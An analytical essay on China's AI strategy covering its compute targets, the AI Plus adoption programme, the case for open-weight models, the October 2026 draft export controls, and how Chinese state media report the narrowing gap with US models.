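China's industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. China had 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, 177 percent more than a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Reaching the target by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 40 percent a year. At the recent pace, China would get there around the end of 2027, so either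 the planners expect a sharp slowdown, perhaps because chips are scarce, or they have chosen a target they are sure to meet.

These numbers weaken the argument that more computing centres would close the gap. Official capacity nearly tripled in a year when Chinese laboratories were still complaining of a severe shortage. One reason may be that customers used up the new capacity, as Lin Junyang said happened at Alibaba. Another is that an EFLOPS total includes chips of different brands in different cities, which a laboratory can't combine for one training run.

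The slides Li saw in 2024 already described the problem of incompatible Chinese chips. A rule that 80 percent of the technology must be Chinese could make the problem worse if each region buys from a different supplier, or better if everyone settles on Huawei.

Officials seem to know this, and they defend coordination more openly than any other part of the programme. The industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it could monitor computing power across the whole country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), and it is building a unified national network. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) describes computing power as indispensable digital infrastructure, with examples from traffic management and factory scheduling. That reasoning would hold even if China were ahead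 of the United States. A national network works well for serving models, since a request from Shanghai can go to a machine in Inner Mongolia, but connections between cities are far too slow for scattered centres to work as one machine for training.

Money also can't buy chips that nobody can make. As long as Huawei's output and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limit the number of chips available, a larger budget for data centres will mostly raise prices or pay for data centres that sit empty. The chip fund has the best case of all these instruments because it can pay for the factories that would raise that limit, but it is also the slowest.

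### The case for adoption

Some Chinese officials and scholars would rather spend on using AI than on catching up with the best American models. In a May 2024 lecture to the standing committee of the national legislature, the computer scientist Sun Ninghui said that the United States prefers the high returns of the virtual economy, while China develops the virtual economy alongside the real economy of equipment, electric cars and high-speed rail (translated in *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"*, 2024).

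In August 2025 the State Council made AI adoption a national programme, AI Plus. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030, but doesn't define penetration. "Smart devices" include phones, cars and wearables, so China could meet the target largely through people replacing their phones.

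The planning commission explained the programme by citing differing views of what AI is for, a poor match between suppliers and users, and trouble with the "last mile" of putting AI to work, according to cnyes, a Taiwanese financial news site. None of these reasons involves American models.

Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that the document doesn't mention AGI or chips. He took this as a sign that the government puts more weight on spreading AI through the economy, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. The Chinese text doesn't mention AGI, but it does mention chips. Item 9 calls for support for "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" (人工智能芯片攻坚创新), for the software that goes with them and for very large computing clusters. Item 13 promises more financial and fiscal support for AI.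 Still, Gong's description of the emphasis is fair, because chips get half a sentence and the document discusses farm machinery, elder care and school lessons at much greater length.

Telling foreigners that China only wants better factories was also convenient, because that sounds less threatening than racing towards AGI. According to Luo, the five-year plan adopted two months later does include looking for ways to reach AGI. Beijing is funding both that effort and the improvement of factories.

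The case for adoption rests on the idea that a model a few months behind the best is good enough for most work. That is surely true for a hospital scheduling appointments or a factory checking parts. The obstacles CAICT listed also support this idea, since a company with poor data and no one to install the system gains little from a slightly better model. Zhang Yutong, the president of Moonshot, said at Davos that scarcity had made Chinese laboratories efficient and that hers had built a comparable model with 1 percent of the resources of leading competitors. Her figure, like Liang's one-twentieth, is a developer's own estimate. If it were typical, it would weaken the case for subsidising compute.

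The idea works less well where the best model can do something the next one can't, as in hacking, long programming jobs or AI research. A country that stopped trying to build the best models would have to depend on others for those abilities or wait for them.

Adoption also uses up the compute that laboratories want for research. Xu Tianyi reports that ByteDance's Doubao models processed 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May 2025, about four times as many as five months earlier. If AI Plus comes close to its targets, this demand will keep growing, and laboratories will have to compete for chips with the hospitals and factories they are meant to serve.

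## The argument for open-source models

A laboratory that publishes its weights doesn't have to supply all the compute its users need, because a hospital or a foreign cloud company can run the model on its own chips. That is an obvious attraction for a country short of chips, though it isn't the reason Chinese officials and founders usually give. They connect open release with the gap in three other ways:

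- Catching up: laboratories that are behind advance faster if they share their work than if each repeats the others' experiments.
- Winning users: a free model that is nearly as good as the best closed one attracts developers, who build on it until it becomes a standard.
- Safety from a cut-off: nobody can take back a model or a program that people have already downloaded.

People often treat the three arguments for open-source models as one, but they assume gaps of different sizes. The argument that open models help China catch up assumes it is well behind. The argument that they win users assumes a small gap, since few people want a free model that can't do the job. The argument that they protect China from being cut off, like the argument for Chinese chips, would hold even if there were no gap.

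### Liang's 2024 interview

In July 2024 DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng gave a long interview to Anyong, a sub-brand of the Chinese technology news company 36Kr. DeepSeek was still little known abroad. Two months earlier it had released V2, an open-weight model priced at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. The big Chinese internet companies had cut their own prices in response. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the interview.

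When asked what DeepSeek was really betting on, Liang said that Chinese AI couldn't go on following forever. People often spoke of a one- or two-year gap with the United States, he said, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", and China would always be a follower unless that changed.

Zhao Hejuan of TMTPost had made a similar objection to time lags that May, and concluded that China was ten years behind. Liang was more hopeful. He thought some Chinese company had to try things nobody had done before, and that young researchers trained in China could do it.

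Liang also estimated the gap in terms of compute, saying that the best Chinese models needed four times as much as the best foreign ones for the same result. Weaker designs and training methods doubled the compute needed, and learning less from the same data doubled it again. This was his reason for not copying the design of Meta's Llama, although most Chinese companies did. He thought Llama was two generations behind the best models in efficiency, so companies that copied it would start with the same disadvantage. DeepSeek instead redesigned attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, and reduced its memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount.

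Liang blamed the habit of imitation on 30 years in which Chinese technology companies had waited for Western inventions and made money from applications. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, everyone from investors to the big companies thought the gap was too large and chose to work on applications. In his account, believing in a large gap had helped to keep China behind. He said the country lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people, not capital. He mentioned only briefly that DeepSeek's own problem was the ban on advanced chips. By May 2026, when he was raising money, he was telling investors that every other shortfall came from a lack of compute.

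The interviewer asked how DeepSeek would protect itself if it gave its inventions away. Liang replied that secrecy offers only temporary protection in a fast-moving field and that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's value lay in what its team had learned, that it lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers enjoyed seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". OpenAI and the French company Mistral had moved from open to closed models, but Liang said DeepSeek would not, because building a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

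A laboratory can do original work without publishing it, as OpenAI has shown, and it can publish the weights of an imitation. Liang's remarks about the ecosystem connect originality to openness. He attributed Nvidia's lead to a Western community of researchers and companies who could see where the technology was going, while Chinese chip designers found out second-hand. Original work at DeepSeek would help those designers only if they could read about it. That is a good reason for China to want DeepSeek to publish, but a weaker one for DeepSeek's owners, who pay for the research.

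CGTN retold the interview for foreigners on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1 and Liang attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. The article, Zhao Chenchen's *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (2025), gives the originality remark in Chinese and English, followed by the passage on Nvidia. It leaves out everything Liang had said about open source, along with the fourfold estimate and the complaint about chip bans. It introduces the Nvidia passage by saying that China needs to "build its own technological ecosystem", whereas Liang had said only that it needed one like the West's. The omissions may not have been deliberate, since the article is a short profile drawn from two interviews, but they turned a case for joining in global research and sharing the results into something closer to a case for self-reliance. Liang had been admitting a weakness in July 2024, but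 the timing of the article made his words read like a promise he had kept, because they appeared beside the news that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in the American download charts.

### Catching up by sharing

Wang Zhe of Beihang University and Xue Lan of Tsinghua argue more directly that open models help China catch up. They say these models let Chinese companies explore different technical paths, pass abilities on to one another and spread the cost of development. Luong (2026) reports their view in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Luong describes a feedback loop in which each published improvement is the starting point for the next. For example, DeepSeek used R1 to train a smaller model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and reported that it could beat OpenAI's o1-mini.

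Liang's estimate gives an idea of how much sharing could achieve. If Chinese laboratories have a seventh of the Americans' compute and need four times as much for the same result, they are at a 28-fold disadvantage (7 × 4). If they rediscovered everything the Americans know about efficiency and shared it with one another, the disadvantage would fall to sevenfold, but only chips could remove the rest.

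Sharing probably does less than this to narrow the gap itself, because most of what a leading Chinese laboratory publishes helps weaker Chinese ones catch up with it, and American laboratories can read the same papers. Luong reports that, among open frontier models, R1 popularised the large-scale use of mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word. These designs and step-by-step reasoning are now standard in leading models everywhere. A published method narrows the gap only if the Americans already had it or can't make much use of it. A follower gains most from the leader's openness, as Chinese companies did from Llama, but the leading American laboratories now publish little.

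The strongest argument for open-source models is that they reduce duplicated research. More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful open models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (December 2025). If they all worked in secret, they would use scarce compute on many of the same failed experiments. Liang would prefer fewer companies, and a merger would pool their chips as well as their findings, but publishing avoids some of the duplication without a merger. But other laboratories can't repeat the training without the data, which most Chinese developers keep private.

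The government has encouraged open source since its AI plan of 2017, long before people began estimating how many months Chinese language models lagged. Meinhardt and colleagues report that AI Plus, the adoption programme of August 2025, asks academic institutions to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they judge their staff. This is a simple way to recognise researchers who spend a year maintaining shared software and may have no paper to show for it, but it doesn't oblige companies to release anything.

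Luong associates state support with the rise in Chinese open models, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025 in Epoch AI's database. The American total rose from 213 to 622 over the same period. Chinese officials put the Chinese total at 1,509 in July 2025, but counts can be much higher if they include every adaptation of an existing model. None of these totals shows that the policy caused the growth. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support and gained political recognition only after its V3 model had attracted attention.

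### Winning users

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi urged countries to seize a historic opportunity "to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to the official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He said AI should not be a solo performance by one country, and opposed stretching the idea of national security too far. He didn't mention a gap between Chinese and American models.

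Xi mentions open source only in that one phrase of the speech, and none of his specific promises involves model weights. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The models have to come from companies. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, thinks Beijing hopes the rest of the world will adopt them, creating overseas markets for Chinese technology, as Zheng (2026) reports in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*. In the same article, Triolo expects the real competition to be over whose technology the developing world adopts, and he considers China's open models more than good enough for most tasks.

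There is evidence that many developers have adopted them already. Most of it comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

| Measure | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | Chinese developers 17.1 percent, American 15.8 percent | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Most downloaded family of language models | September 2025 | Qwen overtook Llama | Meinhardt and colleagues |
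| New adapted models based on Chinese ones | September 2025 | 63 percent | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Ten most downloaded models | 8 November to 8 December 2025 | Seven Chinese | Luong |
| Published adaptations of Qwen | End of 2025 | More than 100,000 | Luong |

The Chinese lead in downloads is only 1.3 percentage points, and about two-thirds of downloads were of models from neither group. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A single downloaded copy may serve a million people, and a company's automated tests may download a new copy every night that no one uses. The 63 percent figure covers only adaptations that people chose to upload, and a business that adapts Qwen for its own customers doesn't need to upload its version.

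Popular models also tend to be small. The most downloaded one in late 2025 was a ByteDance tool for describing videos, adapted from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. People choose it because it is good enough for a narrow job, so its popularity is weak evidence about the gap between frontier models. Since nobody can download GPT or Claude, these rankings also leave out the American models that Chinese companies most want to beat.

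They do show that many people will accept a model that isn't the best. Price is one reason. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on Artificial Analysis' index, but by Luong's figures Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Open release helps keep prices down because any cloud company can offer the same weights and undercut the developer.

It is less clear that wide use makes a model a standard. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, and a government will probably not rebuild such a model every few months. Most developers can switch more easily. Meta's Llama was the most popular model family until Qwen, a newcomer that was also free, overtook it.

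Luong argues that the data China gains from adoption will be a more durable benefit. Open models make it cheap for factories and logistics firms to use AI. Their machines produce data that isn't on the internet, and developers use it to make better models, which more factories then adopt. Because small models are enough for much of this, American chip controls would do little to stop this cycle.

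The middle of that chain is a problem because a factory that runs an open model on its own computers sends data back to the developer only if the two agree on it. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence*, list this kind of data loop among the advantages of closed models, because a company that runs the service controls the feedback. Some Chinese users do share what they learn. State media reported that local governments using DeepSeek's models kept its developers informed. But Tang Jie complained in *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered". Luong's example of the loop is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection saved a little over 1 million yuan a year. The savings show that the inspection system was useful, but not that its data improved any model.

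### Safety from a cut-off

In March 2025 the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* (Long, Liu et al., 2025). The paper opens with a Stanford ranking from November 2024, in which China came second with 40.17 points, far behind the United States with 70.06. Long, Liu and colleagues regard open source as a key reason for recent progress in AI and conclude that China should build up its open-source ecosystem quickly.

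The ranking is a weak basis for that conclusion because it measures countries' overall strength in AI. The researchers say China trailed most clearly in research spending, talent and infrastructure. Publishing more models would do little to improve any of these directly, and someone could cite the same 30 points to support a request for more university places or data centres.

Long and colleagues argue more convincingly that Chinese AI companies depend on foreign technology. The companies build their software on foreign tools such as PyTorch, release it under licences written by American foundations, and store it on American platforms, mainly GitHub and Hugging Face. The researchers fear that Washington could cut off access. GitHub once restricted developers in Iran and Syria, and in January 2025 a US senator, Josh Hawley, introduced a bill that would have ended American cooperation with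 China on AI. The researchers also note that people in China can no longer reach Hugging Face directly. They don't say why, but Beijing, rather than Washington, probably blocked it through its own internet controls.

Open source therefore gives only partial protection. Washington can't delete a copy of PyTorch from a computer in Hangzhou, but it could make it hard for the owner to get updates or work with PyTorch's developers. The researchers want China to have its own platforms for code, models and data, and "independent and controllable" chips to run them on. They also want a shared national collection of training text and a foundation for AI infrastructure with DeepSeek at its centre. They would combine this with light regulation and rewards for people who contribute to shared projects.

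These platforms would make it harder to win users. In late 2024 GitHub had almost 10 million developers in China and 17 million in India, and the researchers concede that Chinese platforms have little appeal abroad. Moving to them would leave Chinese developers less exposed to American sanctions, but it would also distance them from the foreigners who are supposed to adopt their work. Developers could avoid most of this problem by copying everything to a Chinese platform while continuing to publish on the American ones.

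For China's own users, the threat of a cut-off is a reason to have Chinese models, but it doesn't matter much whether they are open. A bank in Shanghai that lost access to ChatGPT could replace it just as well with a closed model from Alibaba, as long as Alibaba kept offering it.

Openness does more for foreign users of Chinese models. A company in Brazil that has downloaded Kimi can keep using it if Moonshot fails or either government bans the service. It can also run the model on Nvidia chips in a local data centre. Moonshot itself may no longer be able to rent those chips under the American rule of November 2026. Downloads let Moonshot keep its presence abroad, though it may earn nothing from them, and the downloaded copy will soon be out of date.

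### Closed models and money

At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Tang Jie warned that open releases let Chinese laboratories "feel good" while the gap persists. The warning is fair when applied to download counts, which can rise while a country's best model falls further behind. It is not an objection to releasing models openly, and Tang's company has continued to do so.

Alibaba's behaviour is more of a problem for the argument. The company has the most popular open models in the world, but in mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and said the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). If customers will pay for a model because it is among the best, its owner loses more by giving it away. Baidu moved in the opposite direction, releasing the weights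 of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 under pressure from open competitors. Until then, its chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models.

Zheng and Li find a similar pattern in the history of software. Netscape opened its browser's code after losing to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Google later built Chrome on open code, and in 2019 Microsoft gave up and adopted the same code for its own browser. If openness appeals mainly to companies that are behind, Chinese laboratories will have less reason to publish their best models as the gap closes, and could abandon the openness that the catching-up argument recommends. Two companies are too few to establish this pattern, and Alibaba may publish its models simply to sell more cloud services.

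Chinese researchers most often object to open models over revenue. Long and colleagues write that open models lack a lasting way to make money, and Zheng and Li call profit a major challenge. They recommend that the government respect each company's choice between open and closed. Alibaba can give away a model and charge for the cloud computing that runs it, but DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud business. At least 72 local government bodies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, but they didn't need to pay for the weights. Companies that use Moonshot's Kimi K2 commercially must credit the model if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, but the licence doesn't require them to pay. Investors have been more optimistic. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of open models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and its shares doubled on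 the first day, though that isn't evidence of profits.

Liang answered in 2024 that DeepSeek priced its service slightly above cost and didn't need a larger profit. In 2026 he promised that DeepSeek would release the same model it uses itself. This addresses the suspicion that laboratories publish a weaker version and keep the best for themselves. If he keeps the promise, outsiders will be able to measure DeepSeek's real lag. But the company now has outside shareholders to satisfy. A laboratory can also compromise by selling access first and publishing later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

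### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, in large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment. In the meantime, companies must register before they export anything on the proposed list.

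The commerce ministry explained in a published interview how the draft would treat the various ways in which a Chinese model can reach foreigners:

| Route abroad | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not controlled |
| Use through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not controlled |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
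| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

With an automatic licence, a company can go ahead more or less as soon as it files the form. Such a licence presumably doesn't apply to technologies on the banned part of the list, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ministries would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence or core government work.

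The draft makes it easier to release a restricted model to everyone than to install it for one foreign customer. Preventing misuse alone would call for the opposite, because a supplier can vet a customer but not everyone on the internet. The rule makes more sense if officials also want Chinese models to spread, and the ministry lists encouraging open source among its aims. It also promises extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi celebrated in July.

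Besides open-source releases, automatic licences cover Chinese-run data centres abroad, having chips made in foreign factories, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Most of these activities require something that Chinese companies can't get enough of at home. The ministries have been careful not to let their own controls widen the compute gap.

Xinhua reported that the ministry's spokesperson called the draft routine, said it wasn't aimed at any country, and gave keeping AI under human control as a reason, as Xi had in Shanghai. Officials didn't justify the draft by the gap with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributed the draft to national security and competition with Washington. The analysts quoted by *Global Times* said that China used to depend on importing technology and now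 exports it as well, so it needs to stop core technologies from leaking out. That reasoning depends on a small gap, or on a Chinese lead in some fields, since there is little point in guarding technology that everyone else has already surpassed.

So far the procedure seems quick. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Still, officials now hear about such releases in advance and could start refusing them by changing the rules for automatic licences. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that a serious accident or a security threat might lead Beijing to restrict open models. The ministry has promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer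 advanced, so the controls will apply mainly to the Chinese models closest to the American frontier, which are the most likely to win users abroad.

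## The small gap in state media

The analysts who explained October's draft export controls in *Global Times* took a small gap for granted. Other writers in the Chinese press cite a figure, usually from an American source, and draw one or more of these conclusions from it:

- China's way of developing AI works. This assumes that Chinese methods narrowed the gap, rather than distillation or rented American chips.
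- American export controls have failed. This assumes that China would have done no better without them.
- The two countries are equals and should cooperate. This assumes that equals have more reason to cooperate than to race.

### Proof that China's approach works

On 6 March 2026, during the annual session of the National People's Congress, *China Daily* published *China's top AI models match US peers as chip self-sufficiency doubles* (Jiang, 2026), which reported that leading Chinese language models had drawn level with the best American ones. The article relies on one economist, Yu Xianrong of the American bank Citi, and gives no test score or ranking. Citi also calculated that China's self-sufficiency in chips had doubled in ten years.

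Chinese chips probably did little to help the models catch up, although putting the two claims in one headline suggests that they helped. Jiang doesn't say what the rate doubled from. By Tiffert's more generous count, factories in China met 15.9 percent of the country's chip demand in 2020, and twice that would still be less than half the official target for 2025. The rate also seems to cover chips of every kind, while Chinese laboratories were still training frontier models largely on Nvidia-class hardware abroad. Yu was explaining why investors had become keener on Chinese shares, which doesn't require a precise estimate of the gap.

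Six weeks later, in the same newspaper, Cheng (2026) wrote in *Report affirms China's AI rise* that China was catching up "despite a 23-fold US investment advantage", and took this as the end of a long-assumed American lead. By this reasoning, China's methods must be better, because it gets nearly the same result for a small fraction of the money.

The 23-fold figure comes from Stanford's AI Index and covers private investment only. In Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, warns that the figure leaves out Chinese government funds and infrastructure and shouldn't be read as the gap in total investment. American private investment was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk (2026), so China's was about $12 billion. By comparison, China's third government chip fund alone is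 worth $47.5 billion, although it will spend that over many years. Followers also need less money than leaders because they can copy discoveries that others paid for.

Qian and colleagues used a similar difference in investment to argue that the Chinese state should spend more, while Cheng treats it as evidence of Chinese thrift. Both readings could be partly right, but a writer who thinks China has caught up through cheap methods has a weaker case for large subsidies.

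Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts were more cautious about the Chinese approach. ChinaTechNews reported in July that they thought Chinese companies may give up some performance for efficiency, and that it was too early to tell whether this or the American reliance on Nvidia chips would get better results. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) also reported the Stanford finding in English without celebrating it. It described a phase of diminishing returns from technology, in which attention was moving from test scores to infrastructure and jobs.

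### Have the export controls failed?

Cai's interview first appeared in Chinese on Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, and Cai's research centre at Fudan published an English version on 12 August 2026. Cai argues that Kimi K3 shows American restrictions on chips and compute "have failed to prevent Chinese models from approaching the global frontier", and adds that, by Moonshot's own account, the model is still weaker overall than the best closed American models.

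Whether the controls failed depends on what Washington wanted from them. In Cai's history, the first Trump administration targeted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration tried to limit how capable Chinese models could become by controlling every input needed to build them, from design software to high-bandwidth memory. The second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology.

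If the chip controls were meant to keep Chinese models far from the frontier, a lag of about three months is good evidence that they failed. Epoch AI's estimates support Cai on this point, since the average lag shrank by about three months after the first controls on AI chips.

If the controls were meant to slow China down, the size of the gap can't show whether they worked, because nobody knows how Chinese laboratories would have done with all the chips they wanted. They might have caught up by now, or moved ahead. Moonshot also developed Kimi K3 with Nvidia chips rented abroad, which American rules allowed until November 2026. Its success shows that controls with this large loophole didn't stop a good laboratory, but it is poor evidence of what controls would do without it. Moonshot expects much slower releases if it loses access to those chips.

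Graylin and colleagues heard requests from Chinese companies in Shanghai for relief from Washington's controls, which also count against the broader claim. The companies would hardly have asked if the controls did nothing. The controls can have hurt China without stopping it, but a writer who says only that they failed leaves out the harm.

Cai also doubts the popular idea that American pressure makes China stronger. In Cai's view, pressure first raises costs, then encourages Chinese substitutes, and might raise China's capabilities only after a long time. If Chinese companies respond by duplicating one another's work or making inferior copies, the pressure could "entrench the technology gap" instead.

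According to Cai, Washington most fears that a ban on Chinese models would turn a race to match American closed models into a worldwide contest between open-source systems. On 10 August, *People's Daily* reported that an association of nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups had written to the American government to oppose limits on their use of Chinese open-weight models. The newspaper concluded that these models were changing from an option into a necessity for many foreign developers. The letter shows that some American companies want to keep using the models, perhaps mainly because they are cheap, but it doesn't show that the companies couldn't manage without them.

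### From 2.7 percent to cooperation

The argument that China and the United States are equals gets its fullest treatment in an article that *China Daily* published on 18 August 2026. Its authors work at the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, a think tank at Renmin University in Beijing. The institute also posted the article in Chinese, as Shen and Dong (2026), *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*. The headline means "Frontier model gap only 2.7%! US-China AI competition is now neck and neck". The argument has four steps:

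1. The "comprehensive performance gap" between leading Chinese and American models is just 2.7 percent.
2. Models from the two countries have taken turns at the top since early 2025, so the countries are now progressing in parallel (并跑).
3. Together they hold most of the world's AI resources.
4. So they should cooperate on helping developing countries, on AI risks, and on problems such as climate change and disease.

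Shen and Dong took the 2.7 percent figure from Stanford's AI Index, but not the word "comprehensive", which is a poor description of a difference between two models' Arena ratings. Stanford HAI does write that the two countries have traded the lead several times. Its example is DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, which it describes as briefly ahead of the best American models in one passage and 5 points behind them in another.

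Shen and Dong mention that the United States makes more of the top models and has more elite researchers. (In Jiang's March article, Yu had credited China with more top researchers than the United States.) But they leave out the 23-fold difference in private investment and Stanford's count of 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Adding the two countries' resources together hides how unevenly those resources are divided.

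Shen and Dong's figures on computing power are weaker still. They cite an Oxford study to claim that the main AI computing clusters are concentrated in the two countries, with 26 in the United States and 22 in China. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study counted 132 such clusters in 33 countries. China and the United States therefore have 36 percent of them, and the European Union, with 27, has more than either. The researchers also counted only the public data centres of nine cloud companies and did not weight them by size. A count of 26 to 22 makes the countries look nearly equal, when the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Shen and Dong could have made better use of another finding in the study, that the United States and China are among the very few countries whose own companies run AI data centres at home.

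Even if China and the United States were equal in AI, it wouldn't follow that they should cooperate, because two equal rivals might each race harder if either could win. The specific proposals hardly depend on the gap either. China could use year-old models to train engineers in developing countries. Cooperation on AI risks makes sense once both countries have models that can do serious harm, even if one country's models are better.

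A small gap improves China's standing in any talks, because Washington can't easily write the rules without a country whose models are nearly as good. The leading side may also give away less by sharing safety tests. But a government with a lead of only a few months might guard it more closely. The Associated Press quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile", which would worry American officials more than reassure them.

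Cai makes a better case for cooperation, one that doesn't depend on the gap being small. Cai looks for risks that cross borders, that no country can handle alone, and that the two sides can address without revealing their most sensitive technology. The most urgent is that AI could lead to a military miscalculation, so the two governments should affirm that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. They could also agree on how to test models for dangerous abilities and warn each other of serious accidents. Cai doesn't expect them to share much about training data, advanced chips or military uses.

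The interviewer asked Cai about the American AI critic Gary Marcus, who thinks that China has nearly caught up and that Washington should therefore stop treating AI as a zero-sum game. Cai agreed that the two countries should leave room for cooperation but said it couldn't replace competition. Cai argued that model capabilities spread easily but chips, compute and data remain scarce, so the two countries would still have those to compete over even if the gap in models closed.

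At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries have strong AI capabilities and that there is more scope for cooperation than competition, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China-U.S. AI Dialogue Takes Another Step Forward* (2026). This premise is looser than parity and easier to defend, and a new American model can't make it out of date.

### Three accounts of Bloomberg's 3 percent

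On 5 October 2026, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent. Phoenix, a commercial news site, reported the figure that day in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). Guancha reported it on 6 October in Ruan (2026), *美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低*, and *China Daily* did so on 9 October.

Phoenix and Guancha both printed the LiveBench scores, which were 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. DeepSeek's score was 2.8 percent lower, so Bloomberg's 3 percent figure is almost certainly a difference in LiveBench scores. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. *China Daily* left out the scores and the ranking, so its readers couldn't tell what the 3 percent measured.

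All three outlets reported Lea's doubts about how long the American lead would last. The two Chinese sites also kept his warnings that rankings change and that a good score doesn't guarantee income. Ruan also reported that Lea thought China's AI industry might not make a profit until 2030, because more than 1,100 large language models were competing for low-margin business. Lea thought the industry needed fewer companies and more sensible prices, and that Chinese models might face American bans. *China Daily* included none of these warnings, only his prediction that Chinese companies could win a larger share of the world market.

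China Daily supported that prediction with figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, with about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days. This is good evidence of demand for cheap Chinese models. But many OpenAI and Anthropic customers buy directly from those companies, so OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the Chinese share.

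*China Daily* reported weaknesses that the two Chinese sites didn't mention. Yu Xiaohui said that China trailed in original innovation, reasoning and tool use, and that developers lost time adapting models to Chinese chips with incompatible software. Tang Jie wanted better high-end chips and more breakthroughs that begin in China. These remarks fill the last three of 14 paragraphs, so readers who stop early would miss them. News reports often leave qualifications to the end, and Ruan and Phoenix put Lea's warnings there too, so the placement isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda.

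So *China Daily* replaced an American analyst's commercial warnings with Chinese experts' technical ones. The technical warnings suit Beijing better because they support its existing policies, such as making better chips and funding basic research. Doubts about profits could put off the foreign customers and investors that Chinese companies want.

According to Phoenix, Bloomberg also wrote that China's progress cast doubt on whether American export limits were working. Neither *China Daily* nor Guancha included this. Their omission is harder to explain, because the point would have suited both a state newspaper and a nationalist website.

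### Pride abroad and warnings at home?

One might expect Chinese media to boast to foreigners and warn people at home, where the party wants everyone to keep working. Eight texts from 2026, counting Shen and Dong's article once in each language, allow a modest test of this idea.

| Text | Language | In China's favour | Weaknesses mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, March | English | Models match American ones | None |
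| Shen and Dong, August | English | 2.7 percent gap | Fewer elite researchers and top models |
| China Daily, October | English | 3 percent gap | Reasoning, tool use, chips, original research |
| Shen and Dong, August | Chinese | 2.7 percent gap | Fewer elite researchers and top models |
| Ruan, October | Chinese | 3 percent gap | Profits, too many competitors, possible bans |
| Phoenix, October | Chinese | 3 percent gap | Few models in the top 15, hard to earn money |
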